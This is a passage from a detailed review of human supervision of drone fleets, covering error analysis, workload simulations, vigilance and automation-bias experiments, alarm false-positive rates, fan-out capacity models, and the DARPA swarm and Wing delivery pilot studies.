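| Workspace design | Keep conversations and visitors away from the supervisor |
| Control station design | Separate the controls for landing and returning |
| Display design | Show how many minutes remain before the drone must land |
| Procedure design | State who responds to a battery alert, and how soon |
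| Training | Practise alerts in which the drone does not turn back |
| Drone autonomy | Let the drone find a landing place by itself |
| Decision support | Have software rank the landing places within range |
| Organisational support | Pay for prompt repairs to faulty equipment |
| Personnel selection | Choose people who can decide quickly under pressure |

When the team traced every error through its causes, it found that all nine classes of mitigation might help with all six classes of error. That result is too general to guide a designer, and ASSURE declined to recommend any class over another on this basis. The method is more useful for a single error with a known cause, as in the battery example.

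The catalogue also focuses more on the affected drone than on the next one. Its brief list of responses calls for the supervisor to contact another party after a crash. At Tolleson, that would have protected the second drone only if the person contacted had stopped it from leaving. ASSURE's task ranking would not have suited the second drone either, because it treats putting a drone on hold as a low-priority task that other work may interrupt, while landing it or sending it home has high priority.

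### Ways to err are not a rate of error

The fire scenario has more tasks than the delivery scenario and nearly twice as many ways to fail.

| | Delivery | Fire |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks | 11 | 19 |
| Possible outcomes | 132 | 244 |
| Successful outcomes | 54 | 101 |
| Failed outcomes | 78 | 143 |
| Decision errors | 33 | 66 |
| Skill-based errors | 29 | 68 |
| Perceptual errors | 20 | 39 |
| Knowledge errors | 17 | 27 |
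| Violations | 25 | 39 |

The counts for the error classes add up to more than the number of failed outcomes because one failure can belong to several classes. Forgetting an instruction, for instance, could reflect poor training or a lapse of memory. It is a coincidence that there are 78 failed delivery outcomes and 78 causes of decision errors.

Of the 78 possible failed delivery outcomes, 65 occur before the supervisor executes anything, so better buttons would address only the other 13. But ASSURE did not estimate how likely any failure is, and it warns that decision and skill-based errors may not be more frequent or more severe than the others. For example, a supervisor might make one kind of perceptual error every day and never make most of the 33 decision errors.

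The totals also depend on how finely the analysts divide the work, because splitting one task into two can add errors to the total without making the job harder. ASSURE lists 20 fire tasks in one place and 19 in another, apparently because it sometimes counts speaking and listening separately.

ASSURE nevertheless suggests that teaching supervisors to recognise critical situations may matter more than teaching them facts by rote. The advice is sensible, but the counts only weakly support it. Knowledge errors could have the fewest entries in the table and still cause the most harm if a supervisor forgot one fact that was often needed.

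### Why the hundredth drone adds less work than the second

The team next simulated the supervisor's workload, meaning the demands on thinking, senses and movement at a given moment. The team used IMPRINT Pro, a US Army modelling tool that represents a job as a network of tasks, each with a duration and a workload. The tool doesn't simulate a particular screen, so the results can't be used to compare displays.

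IMPRINT Pro normally adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone. The team considered this unrealistic for someone watching up to 100 aircraft but found no suitable measurements for groups larger than about 10 to 15, so it turned to research on how people look for things on a screen. It concluded that workload should rise in proportion to the time spent searching, and chose a logarithmic function, in which each extra drone adds less workload than the one before.

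With *N* as the number of drones, simple versions of the two models are:

Linear: workload = 10 + 2 × (*N* − 1)

Logarithmic: workload = 10 + 18 × log₁₀ *N*

The constants here are invented so that the models agree for one drone and for ten. ASSURE noted that the real rate of increase has to be estimated from how search time changes as more items are displayed.

| Drones | Linear workload | Logarithmic workload |
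|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 28 | 28 |
| 20 | 48 | 33 |
| 50 | 108 | 41 |
| 100 | 208 | 46 |

An experiment with one and ten drones could not distinguish these models, but at 100 drones the linear model gives more than four times the workload of the logarithmic model. If the overload threshold (the score above which a person has more work than they can handle) were 60, the linear model would allow 26 drones and the logarithmic model about 600. A claim about how many drones one person can supervise may therefore depend more on the chosen curve than on evidence about supervisors.

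The logarithmic curve is plausible if trouble stands out, like a red symbol among green ones. It is less plausible if the supervisor has to compare each drone with its flight plan, because checking twice as many drones would then take about twice as long. Neither model covers hazards that don't appear on the screen, such as the crane at Tolleson.

### Predictions for an ordinary shift

The simulated delivery shift begins with drones launching in waves, continues with a steady number in the air, and winds down before each break. At ten drones every 30 seconds, a supervisor has 50 in the air after two and a half minutes. At one drone every 30 seconds, launching 100 takes 50 minutes. Since a delivery lasts at most 20 minutes, the first drones return long before the last one leaves.

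The team tested 355 combinations of conditions, 25 times each. Workload rose most reliably with the number of drones and the number launched at once, though many of the effects were very small. The increase with the number of drones is partly built into the model, since both curves rise with each added drone. The logarithmic curve also ensures that adding drones to an already large group makes little difference.

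The length of the shift, working periods and breaks had no significant effect. However, the simulated supervisor's performance did not decline over time, so the lapses of vigilance that Bainbridge warned about could not have appeared in the results. The finding is therefore not evidence that long shifts are harmless.

### Predictions for emergencies and distractions

The team simulated three unexpected events in the delivery scenario: a lost radio link, a mid-air collision and an emergency in the airspace. In the best case, the supervisor handed the affected drones to a specialist who dealt only with such events. In the worst case, the supervisor handled the event personally.

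Handling a lost link or a collision raised the supervisor's workload more than handing over the drone afterward, which raised it only slightly. An airspace emergency lowered workload because the supervisor grounded some drones or passed them to someone else and had fewer left to watch. A low workload score can therefore occur in a dangerous situation.

The handover also moves work to a specialist whom the team did not model. Industry experts expected about one unexpected event per drone per week. For a hypothetical fleet of 5,000 drones flying 12 hours a day, that is roughly one event a minute. If the drones resolved nine in ten by themselves, the specialists would still receive one every ten minutes. ASSURE describes the weekly figure once as all unexpected events and once as only those that need a supervisor's attention, so it is unclear how many the drones would resolve.

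IMPRINT Pro could not properly represent a supervisor switching between an emergency and the remaining drones, so the simulated supervisor finished handling the emergency before returning to normal monitoring, although the monitoring workload still counted. The team also left out simultaneous events and events that trigger other events. These omissions matter because the Orlando and Tolleson accidents both involved more than one collision.

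As distractions, the team simulated mind-wandering and lack of sleep. Mind-wandering lasted either 30 seconds or two minutes. The team assumed that either lapse would reduce workload by 10%, and that the short one would slow the supervisor's scanning by 10% and the long one by 50%. Workload changed less than the team expected. But a two-minute lapse would be longer than the entire 99-second flight from Amazon's delivery centre to the crane. Because workload falls when a supervisor stops paying attention, the time taken to notice a problem is a better measure of the danger.

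The study simulated supervisors who had slept eight, six, four or two hours on each of the previous four nights. Sleep loss had a negligible effect on workload in the delivery scenario. ASSURE noted that the fatigue model mainly slows people down, so future work should examine how long tasks take and how accurately people do them. The team did examine duration in the fire scenario, and found that tasks took longer when supervisors had slept less.

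The simulated fire supervisor had a very high workload and was often overloaded with only four drones. ASSURE thought this predicted workload was too high, based on field experience. That makes it harder to trust the lower predictions for delivery, which had no comparable check against experience. ASSURE says that experiments with real drones and trained supervisors must verify all the delivery results.

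### What people got wrong after Hurricane Ian

Murphy and colleagues found 51 errors that people actually made in 34 drone missions after Hurricane Ian. Only three missions had none. People flew the drones directly in 17 missions and software flew them in 20, with three missions counted in both. There were 25 errors in manual flight and 26 in autonomous flight.

Most of the errors had little to do with flying. Crews made 13 errors while preparing, three in flight and 35 afterwards, when they mostly mislabelled files or delivered them in the wrong format. The in-flight count is probably too low, because the researchers worked from mission logs kept by the people who received the data. A mistake in the air that didn't spoil the data could easily have gone unrecorded.

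The average of 1.5 errors per mission is a measured rate, which ASSURE's analysis lacks. But nearly all the recorded errors occurred during preparation or after the cruise home, and ASSURE's delivery scenario leaves out both. The errors at Lake Eola also came before takeoff, so an analysis of the cruise alone would have missed them.

The hurricane missions also give reason for caution about training, which ASSURE lists as a remedy for 10 of its 15 categories of cause. Every squad had trained or deployed within the previous year, received a briefing on the data procedures, and carried a written reminder of the required format. Crews still returned misnamed or incorrectly formatted data from 27 missions. Murphy and colleagues suspect that the crews reverted to their own agencies' habits, and that fatigue may have contributed.

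Three errors bear directly on supervision. During autonomous flights, a software bug tilted the camera after takeoff. The drones followed the correct paths and took pictures at the correct intervals, but the pictures were useless, and the responders lost a day each time. The pilots could have seen the tilt on their live displays, but none recognised it. In ASSURE's terms, they may have failed to acquire the information because they did not look at the camera view, or they may have looked and failed to assess what they saw. The logs do not show which. Training pilots to recognise a bad camera angle would help only those who looked, whereas an alarm could also alert those who did not.

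## Experiments on attention during long drone monitoring

In experiments, people become less attentive over a long session, unlike ASSURE's simulated supervisors. How soon and how much their attention declines depend on the task and the person.

### Four hours with little to do

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), participants supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours. Software planned the vehicles' schedules, sometimes imperfectly, and needed human input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time, and their ability to concentrate on the screen declined over the session. Their reaction times also generally decreased, which, taken literally, means they responded faster while paying less attention, perhaps because they had learned the task. Measuring reaction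 times alone could therefore miss a loss of attention.

The best performer spent most of the session watching the screen. The runner-up was distracted for long periods but scored only 1% lower, because he returned his attention to the task regularly enough to help the software when necessary.

Published figures differ on how much of the time the runner-up was distracted. Cummings and colleagues report almost a third. A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, gives 45%, citing Hart's thesis, *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, which apparently covers the same experiment. The higher figure fits better with Cummings and colleagues' finding that four of the top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The best performer was distracted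 for only 10%, so the runner-up must have been one of those four.

The experiment described in PsyPost's *Driving drones can be a drag* suggests that a supervisor can tolerate some distraction if they look back often enough. The article reported that people performed better with a little distraction, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because the researchers did not assign anyone to be distracted and the top scorer was distracted far less than average.

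How often a supervisor needs to check the screen depends on the intervention window. Suppose a supervisor repeatedly watches for two minutes and looks away for one. If a hazard with a 10-second window arose at a random moment, the supervisor would miss the entire window about 28% of the time. With a seven-minute window, like the one before the second drone left for the crane in Tolleson, the supervisor would always be watching for part of it. The runner-up's strategy therefore suits slow problems, such as a draining battery, much better than fast ones.

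### Two hours of checking an aid's advice

In a busier experiment, reported in *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019), 131 psychology students supervised four simulated military drones for two hours after about an hour of training. Something needed their attention about twice a minute, but they rated their workload at only about 36 out of 100.

In the two main tasks, students examined pictures from the drones. In one, they had 30 seconds to count green diamonds among other green shapes. In the other, they had 20 seconds to check whether software had correctly marked the enemy tanks, which differed only slightly from friendly ones. The software recommended an answer each time, and the student confirmed or changed it. Its recommendations were correct 86.7% of the time for 67 students and 60% for the other 64.

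With the less reliable aid, accuracy on the tank task stayed fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes. With the better aid, the main decline was smaller and came between minutes 60 and 90. Accuracy at counting diamonds fluctuated in the first hour but mostly recovered in the second. After 45 minutes, students in both groups let more pictures time out without opening them.

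In standard laboratory tests of vigilance, most of the decline comes in the first 20 to 30 minutes, close to Bainbridge's half-hour. Wohleber's team suggests that attention declined more slowly here because the workload was low. The students could also see the drones nearing the end of their routes, which may have made them try harder at the end. If so, the earlier decline was partly a loss of motivation, which might be easier to fix than exhaustion.

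Personality tests did not predict who would perform well. Students who reported more distress had left more pictures unopened, but they rated their distress at the end, so doing badly may have caused the distress.

The researchers had expected tired students to rely on the aid more, but on the tank task the students agreed with it less as time passed, even when it was usually right. The researchers think the students came to see evaluating the advice as one more task to drop. But the study measured dependence by how often a student's answer matched the aid's, so a student who studied the picture and agreed would count the same as one who clicked "confirm" without looking. Tracking where people look is a more direct test, and Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) analysed visual scanning for this purpose in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*.

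### When an aid is usually right

People check an aid less when it is usually right, because checking rarely changes anything. This saves effort but means they miss the aid's rare errors. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied the first failure after a run of correct advice. They distinguished wrong advice, which a person may follow, from missing advice, which a person may take to mean that nothing is wrong. For example, an aid for monitoring a delivery drone might recommend landing in an occupied garden, or it might give no alert about a battery fault.

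Even the better aid in Wohleber's experiment was wrong about eight of the 60 tank pictures, or roughly one every 15 minutes. A company could hardly operate delivery drones whose software failed that often. With more reliable software, its supervisors might go months without seeing a serious error, so they would have much less reason to keep checking than the students had.

Wickens and Dixon's 2007 review of 20 studies, which Wohleber cites, found that people did worse with an aid than without one when the aid was less than 70% reliable. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* puts the threshold at around 75% and warns that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it. When an aid is more reliable than the person using it, the two together outperform the person alone, but they do worse than if the person always followed the aid, evidently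 because people also override some correct advice.

Wohleber's team chose reliability levels of 60% and 86.7% so that one would fall below, and the other above, the point at which an aid becomes better than no aid. The students with the 60% aid were less accurate than those with the 86.7% aid, but no group worked without an aid, so the experiment cannot show whether the 60% aid was worse than none.

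A reliability figure also depends on how analysts calculate it. An FAA technical note used a meta-analysis of this research to look for an acceptable accuracy level for software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. It warns that different methods of analysis can make the same software appear very accurate or very inaccurate. The choice of method matters especially for alarms that warn of rare hazards.

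### Why most alarms can be false

As an illustration, suppose that 1 interval in 1,000 contains a hazard. An alarm catches 99% of hazards but also sounds in 2% of safe intervals. Over 100,000 intervals, the results would be:

| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm sounds | 99 | 1,998 | 2,097 |
| Alarm stays silent | 1 | 97,902 | 97,903 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms (about 5%) are real, yet the alarm gives the correct indication in 98% of intervals, well above the 70% crossover. The crossover is a poor guide for rare hazards because even a useless alarm that never sounded would be correct in 99.9% of intervals.

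If each interval lasts a minute, a supervisor hears about ten alarms in an eight-hour shift, of which roughly one every two shifts is real. A supervisor who investigates them all finds about 20 false alarms for every hazard. Supervisors learn that the next alarm is probably false, so they finish what they are doing before they look, or silence it. Because they are right 95% of the time, it is hard to train them to take every alarm seriously.

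Catching the last 1% of hazards would barely change the proportion of alarms that are real. Cutting false alarms from 2% of safe intervals to 0.1% would make about half of all alarms real. Designers can often reduce false alarms by raising the alarm's threshold, but the alarm then misses more hazards. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, examined this trade-off with people looking for military targets in a drone simulator. Designers could also make the alarm wait until a warning sign has lasted several seconds, but this uses up part of the intervention window.

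The frequency of hazards matters just as much. If one interval in ten contained a hazard, about 85% of the same alarm's warnings would be real. An alarm can therefore seem much more trustworthy in a test with frequent hazards than in ordinary use.

### Explaining the drones' decisions

A supervisor who can see why a drone did something might be better at spotting its mistakes. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tested this with their redesigned screen, using 78 online workers with no drone experience and seven experts who had flown or developed autonomous drones. Each worker watched one recorded mission of about 90 seconds, and each expert watched all five. The researchers froze each video after a drone had explained its behaviour, then asked viewers what was happening.

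When two events happened at once, 64% of the workers understood both with brief explanations, compared with 48% with detailed ones. The workers were spread across five videos, so this difference is only a few people.

In another video, a drone began tracking a person who was not there. Five of the seven experts believed the false detection. The workers answered only 23% of questions about the situation correctly, compared with 62.5% for a video in which the drone was right.

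Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Their results don't establish this, because every video included some explanation, and people might have accepted the false detection just as readily without one. But the explanations certainly didn't give enough protection against the bias. With one event on screen, more than 80% of the workers checked it on the drone's video, or wanted to. With two events, only about 20% looked at both videos.

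A more direct message worked better. When a drone had a mechanical fault, its status changed to a request for manual control and an icon blinked. Six of the seven experts noticed the fault and said they would have taken over. Such a message helps only with faults that the software can detect, and the imaginary person was not one of them.

### NASA's assistant for wildfire drones

In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested a software assistant with ten certified drone pilots. Each pilot supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire in four trials of about 15 minutes each, two with the assistant and two without. In every trial, either one drone's battery drained unusually fast or visibility fell across the whole area.

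The assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and reported changes in a chat window. When the score reached 50, the assistant recommended a response, such as sending the drones back to base, and selected it on the screen. The pilot decided whether to carry it out.

| Problem | Pilots who acted without the assistant | Pilots who acted with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Battery draining | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
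| Falling visibility | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

When visibility fell, the average time to the first action was 34 seconds with the assistant and 67 seconds without it. The 67-second average leaves out the five pilots who never acted, so the comparison understates the difference.

The study was exploratory, and its abstract reports no significant difference in objective performance. But eight pilots dealt with the battery when they had the assistant and not when they lacked it, while no pilot did the reverse. If the assistant made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

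The pilots rated their situation awareness almost the same with the assistant (27.25 out of 46) as without it (27.40), and their ratings of workload and trust did not differ significantly either. Without the assistant, most pilots missed a failing battery, yet they felt about as aware as when it warned them. They did rate the equipment higher with the assistant when asked whether it gave them enough awareness to deal with unplanned events. Even so, an operator who asks supervisors how aware they felt will learn little about what they missed.

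The researchers scripted the assistant's messages and describe no false alarms or wrong recommendations. Nine pilots followed its advice in both assisted trials, and the tenth once acted before receiving any. Following advice this readily is good when the assistant is correct but would be dangerous if it were mistaken. The study is therefore good evidence that an assistant can help people notice problems, but it does not show whether they would catch the assistant's own errors. In service, most of its warnings might be false, and pilots might respond less reliably.

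### A miniature city in a headset

A better display might help supervisors keep track of the drones without relying on advice. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built one for a mixed-reality headset, which adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of the room. The supervisor sees a miniature three-dimensional model of the buildings, the drones inspecting them and the areas already scanned. The supervisor can enlarge part of the model, change a drone's route, or fly it manually.

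Six experienced pilots used the display for seven-minute simulated missions. The researchers paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked questions. On questions about the drones' status and safety, the pilots scored 0.86 out of 1 with five drones and 0.63 with ten. Everyone used the same display, so the study cannot show whether it was better than a flat map.

An early version of the display automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it, but pilots complained that they lost track of the wider mission. The team replaced this with a gentler zoom. A display that helps with one drone can hide trouble with another, which matters most when a supervisor is already dealing with an emergency.

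FleetScape's seven-minute missions and NASA's 15-minute trials were too short to test the effects of boredom. They show whether a tool helps an operator who has just started monitoring, and the benefit might be smaller or larger after two uneventful hours.

### Scheduled prompts and shorter shifts

Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to reproduce the runner-up's habit of switching attention. Nine MIT students each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions. In one session they heard chimes that sounded more often, then less often, in a regular cycle. The required tasks took up only 2.1% of the time, and the students could use books, laptops and phones.

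The chimes did not improve performance. Scores were slightly lower with them, but the difference was not significant. Some students were confused when a chime sounded while they were already watching. The group had little need of the chimes because they were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in the earlier study.

The least attentive student tended to look back when the chimes were more frequent. He scored above the group average with chimes and below it without them. But his score was lower in the session with chimes, which was also his first, so his results are weak evidence that chimes work for people who are easily distracted.

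Giving supervisors a task may hold their attention better than playing a sound. Wohleber cites a drone simulation in which people became worse at detecting threat warnings within about half an hour. In a follow-up, participants could destroy each threat they detected with a mouse click, and the decline disappeared. This suggests giving supervisors scheduled tasks that are part of the job, such as comparing each drone's battery level with its plan, instead of having them press a button to prove they are awake. These tasks would also take time away from watching for hazards, so an operator would need to test whether the benefit outweighs the lost time.

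Shorter turns for supervisors are reasonable to try, but Wohleber's results do not establish 45 minutes as the limit. The experiment did not test breaks or changes of staff, and accuracy at counting diamonds had already dipped between 15 and 30 minutes. Shorter turns would also mean more handovers, when responsibility can become unclear. If each new supervisor watched for 15 minutes before taking over, as some of Bainbridge's plant operators did, covering 45 minutes would take an hour of staff time, a third more than without the overlap.

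### From students to trained staff

The students in Wohleber's experiment had an hour's training and took part for course credit, with no real aircraft at risk. Professional supervisors would know the system better and have more reason to care. They would also spend many more quiet hours at the screen. Some researchers doubt that laboratory results apply to real monitoring jobs at all, because those jobs often include breaks and laboratory displays can be unusually boring.

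Even in the same laboratory, the students who heard the chimes were distracted far less than the earlier group. They earned $400 each, with a $250 gift card for the best score, and were less prone to boredom than average. It would be unwise to use either group's figure to predict how staff in a delivery company's control room would behave.

Attention problems do occur among professionals. Mkrtchyan and colleagues cite a pilot of Predator military drones who described 90% of the work as sheer boredom, and an airline crew that flew 150 miles past Minneapolis in 2009. In NASA's experiment, eight of ten certified pilots missed the failing battery when they had no help, even though the trial lasted only 15 minutes.

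Experience may help people follow events more than it helps them doubt the software. When given brief explanations, six of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's seven experts understood what both drones were doing, compared with 64% of the untrained workers. But only two of the seven experts realised that one of the drones was reacting to mist that wasn't there.

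## How many drones one person can supervise: a military swarm and a delivery fleet

Even an attentive supervisor has limited time, and each extra drone may take up some of it. Military drones often needed several operators each. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* describes a growing effort to have one operator supervise several drones instead, so researchers looked for a way to calculate how many one person could handle.

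### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work without human attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related the number of robots to two times:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is the average time between one drone's requests for help. Interaction time is how long the person takes to handle a request, including the time to understand what is happening. If each drone needs help every 300 seconds and each request takes 30 seconds, one person can serve ten drones.

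Xu and colleagues used the equation to choose fleet sizes for testing their headset display. In trial runs, pilots took about 51 seconds to replan a route, 38 seconds to take manual control after a collision warning or a loss of GPS, and 5 seconds to relaunch a recharged drone. The equation gave a fleet of about ten, so each drone used about a tenth of the pilot's time. Each drone needed relaunching only once every 526 seconds, which took less than 1% of the pilot's time. Replanning and manual control accounted for nearly all the rest of the time spent on each drone. Faster relaunching would therefore barely increase the fan-out, while a drone that replanned its own route might increase it considerably.

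In the main experiment, however, pilots were much worse at keeping track of ten drones than five, so a fleet just large enough to fill a person's time may already be too large.

Early estimates suggested that one person could control at most about four or five vehicles, or supervise about 12. The equation explains the difference, because a vehicle that steers and navigates by itself can go longer without help. Both limits should therefore change with the drone and the job, rather than being fixed by the human mind.

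### Drones that wait their turn

The simple equation assumes that drones need help one at a time and that the person notices at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, corrected it for the time drones spend waiting. A set of slides by Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, summarises the causes. A drone waits while the operator works out and carries out a solution, while the operator is busy with other drones, and while the operator has yet to respond to a new situation. The operator's work on the solution is already in the interaction time, so a simple version of the correction is:

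fan-out = activity time ÷ (interaction time + time in the queue + time before the operator responds)

If each request in the ten-drone example waits 10 seconds in the queue and another 20 seconds before the supervisor notices it, the fan-out falls from ten to five.

When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting times in a simulation of independent drones, the predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost situation awareness. They also simulated management by exception, in which software acts unless the person objects. This should remove most of the queue of drones waiting for the operator, but delays from lost situation awareness still reduced capacity by 36%. An estimate of ten drones that ignored waiting times would fall to about three in the worst case and about six with management by exception.

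The time a request waits in the queue also rises steeply as the fleet grows. The next table continues the example of one 30-second request per drone every 300 seconds, with requests assumed to arrive at random at a steady average rate.

| Drones | Share of the supervisor's time in use | Average wait before the supervisor starts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 50% | 15 s |
| 8 | 80% | 60 s |
| 9 | 90% | 135 s |
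| 10 | 100% | Keeps growing |

With eight drones, the supervisor is free a fifth of the time, but requests wait a minute on average. That delay could be acceptable for a slowly draining battery, but it is too long for a hazard that requires intervention within 10 seconds. The largest safe fleet therefore depends on the most urgent problem the operator expects the supervisor to solve.

Neglect time has its own weakness because it combines how long a robot can manage alone with how long the person believes it can. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separated the two, tested the result with people, and found that the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) adds that older models assume a person interacts with one robot at a time. That assumption fails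 when a single order can send twenty drones to survey a building.

### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried out group orders of this kind in its OFFSET programme, which held six field exercises at army training sites built to resemble towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Small drones and wheeled robots searched the town for information and for a high-value target. Printed tags stood in for people, clues and explosives. Some had Bluetooth beacons that could "neutralise" a robot, which then had to drop its task and find a simulated medic or return to base.

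The commander worked in an upstairs room, out of sight of the robots, and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The team wrote a mission plan in advance, and the commander released each part of it with a signal. The commander could also give new orders, such as to survey a particular building. Software could then choose nearby robots with the right cameras, and each robot planned its own path. Drones with low batteries could automatically swap places with fresh ones.

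One person commanded the swarm, but many others supported the mission by laying out the robots, changing batteries, acting as safety spotters and telling the commander what to do next.

The figure of 100 robots can include simulated ones. On 16 November, when visitors came to watch, the commander had 91 real robots and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated robots, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, at least 12 of which must have been simulated. Simulated robots add to the commander's work, but they cannot block one another's paths as the real robots often did. The team planned to use 118 real robots the next day, but the mobile network kept failing. On the last day, the team laid out 140 real robots, and two commanders shared the swarm.

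### Estimating workload from body sensors

Asking commanders how busy they are interrupts them, and their answers may be unreliable. Adams and colleagues asked roughly every ten minutes but relied mainly on sensors. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded the commander's speaking rate, volume and pitch, and a meter measured noise in the room.

Neural networks converted 30-second stretches of these recordings into scores for mental, physical, speech and hearing workload. The researchers combined the scores into an overall figure from 0 to 100 every five seconds. They classed 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload, meaning the person had too little to do.

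The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from an earlier model of one person supervising one aircraft. This is a serious gap because the job depends heavily on sight, and an average cannot rise when the commander suddenly has too much to look at. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values from a plausible range. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, which made physical workload look too high. Just before the mission on the visitors' day, the sensor-based estimate of one commander's physical workload was 61, but the commander rated it at 18. These errors may push the overall score in opposite directions, and nobody knows whether they cancel out.

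Of 12,181 usable scores from 12 shifts, 377 (3.1%) reached the overload threshold, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. None fell into underload. The paper gives 3.2% for overload, apparently because it divided by the number of normal scores instead of the total.

The overloads came in clusters. On the visitors' day, 16% of the scores in the first 35 minutes indicated overload, and one stretch of overload later that morning lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. The longest stretch of the exercise lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. The 3% average is a poor guide to safety because a commander who is overloaded for four minutes could miss many short intervention windows.

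### What pushed the commanders into overload

Having many robots in the air rarely overloaded the commanders by itself. They were busiest when the automation stopped handling a task and they had to do it by hand.

Choosing individual robots for an order often added to commanders' workload. The software sometimes assigned real and simulated robots to the same task, and one commander had to select only the simulated ones because launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered people in the launch area. Commanders also struggled to tell which robots were active, neutralised or in need of new batteries. After large launches, many robots blocked one another. The commander usually gave them time to clear the blockage on their own, but intervened early when visitors were watching, which created more work.

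Faulty equipment and conversations with colleagues added to the load. When position reports fell at least half a minute behind, one commander kept issuing orders and later said, "We were flying blind." The longest overload came on 17 November, while the commander was trying to give orders during a series of network and software failures.

Later in that shift the team launched real drones in gusts of up to 28 mph. Some of the older drones began to fall almost immediately, probably because the wind tilted them further than their software allowed. The commander's display was not receiving position reports, and the commander could not order the drones home until about six minutes after the launch. Workload rose during this period, but the scores at 13:30 and 13:40 were 51 and 55, both in the normal range. A workload score measures how hard the supervisor is working, so it can be normal even when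 the supervisor has no means of helping the aircraft.

### What counted as success at Fort Campbell

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!" They base this on the missions the commanders completed, often in difficult conditions, and on workload that mostly stayed within the normal range. On the visitors' day, however, the goals were to launch every working robot at once and keep activity high for half an hour. The paper doesn't report a score for each mission, how many hazards the commander missed, or how many robots waited too long for help.

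Both commanders were developers of the system who had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface three to eight hours a week. The exercise is good evidence that an expert with a large support team can direct about 100 robots, some of them simulated, but weak evidence that an ordinary employee could do the same or that anyone could keep each robot safe.

### Wing's pilots and their simulated fleet

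Julie Adams, who led the Fort Campbell study, saw delivery drones as an obvious civil use for the result. She said in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* that they made business sense at scale but would require one person to be responsible for many aircraft. She then tested the idea with pilots from the delivery company Wing.

Adams, Sanchez and colleagues ran the experiment reported in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) at a Wing training facility, using the company's simulator and its normal delivery screen. (PIC stands for pilot in command.) Seven pilots took part, but the researchers discarded one pilot's results because the simulator had the wrong settings. The other six had supervised drones for an average of about three years.

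The simulated drones flew across a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth. Each pilot had one display showing the drones, another showing crewed aircraft, a weather report and a chat window. The drones accepted and delivered orders automatically. A pilot could pause the system, which stopped new departures but let drones already in the air finish their trips. Wing's pilots can also make drones land immediately, but the researchers left this command out because pilots rarely use it.

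In the first hour-long trial, three pilots supervised 10 launch sites and three supervised 24. The target for both groups was 25 to 30 drones in the air. In the second trial, all six pilots supervised 24 launch sites, and the target was 80 to 100 drones in the air.

Each trial had six ten-minute parts, always in the same order. Three were routine, and between them one crewed aircraft approached the drones, then two did, and finally the weather turned bad. The pilot needed to watch the crewed aircraft, but only the bad weather required a pause, so each trial had just one event in which the pilot was supposed to intervene.

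| | 10 sites, small fleet | 24 sites, small fleet | 24 sites, large fleet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average drones in the air | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload from sensors (0–100) | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload in pilots' own ratings | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Share of glances at the crewed-aircraft display | 44% | 45% | 54% |
| Share of glances at the drone display | 25% | 21% | 19% |
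| Correct answers on situation awareness | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

The sensors showed almost the same workload in every condition, far below the overload threshold of 60. A version of ASSURE's logarithmic model had predicted about 78 for the small fleets and 92 for the large one. Adams and colleagues attribute the overestimates to limitations of the modelling tool and a lack of accurate models for this kind of work.

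A single crewed aircraft raised workload slightly, by about the same amount with small and large fleets. Pilots also clicked and zoomed more often as they looked for information about it. Over the whole trial, they made 22% fewer clicks and zooms with the large fleet than with the small one.

### Where the pilots looked and what they knew

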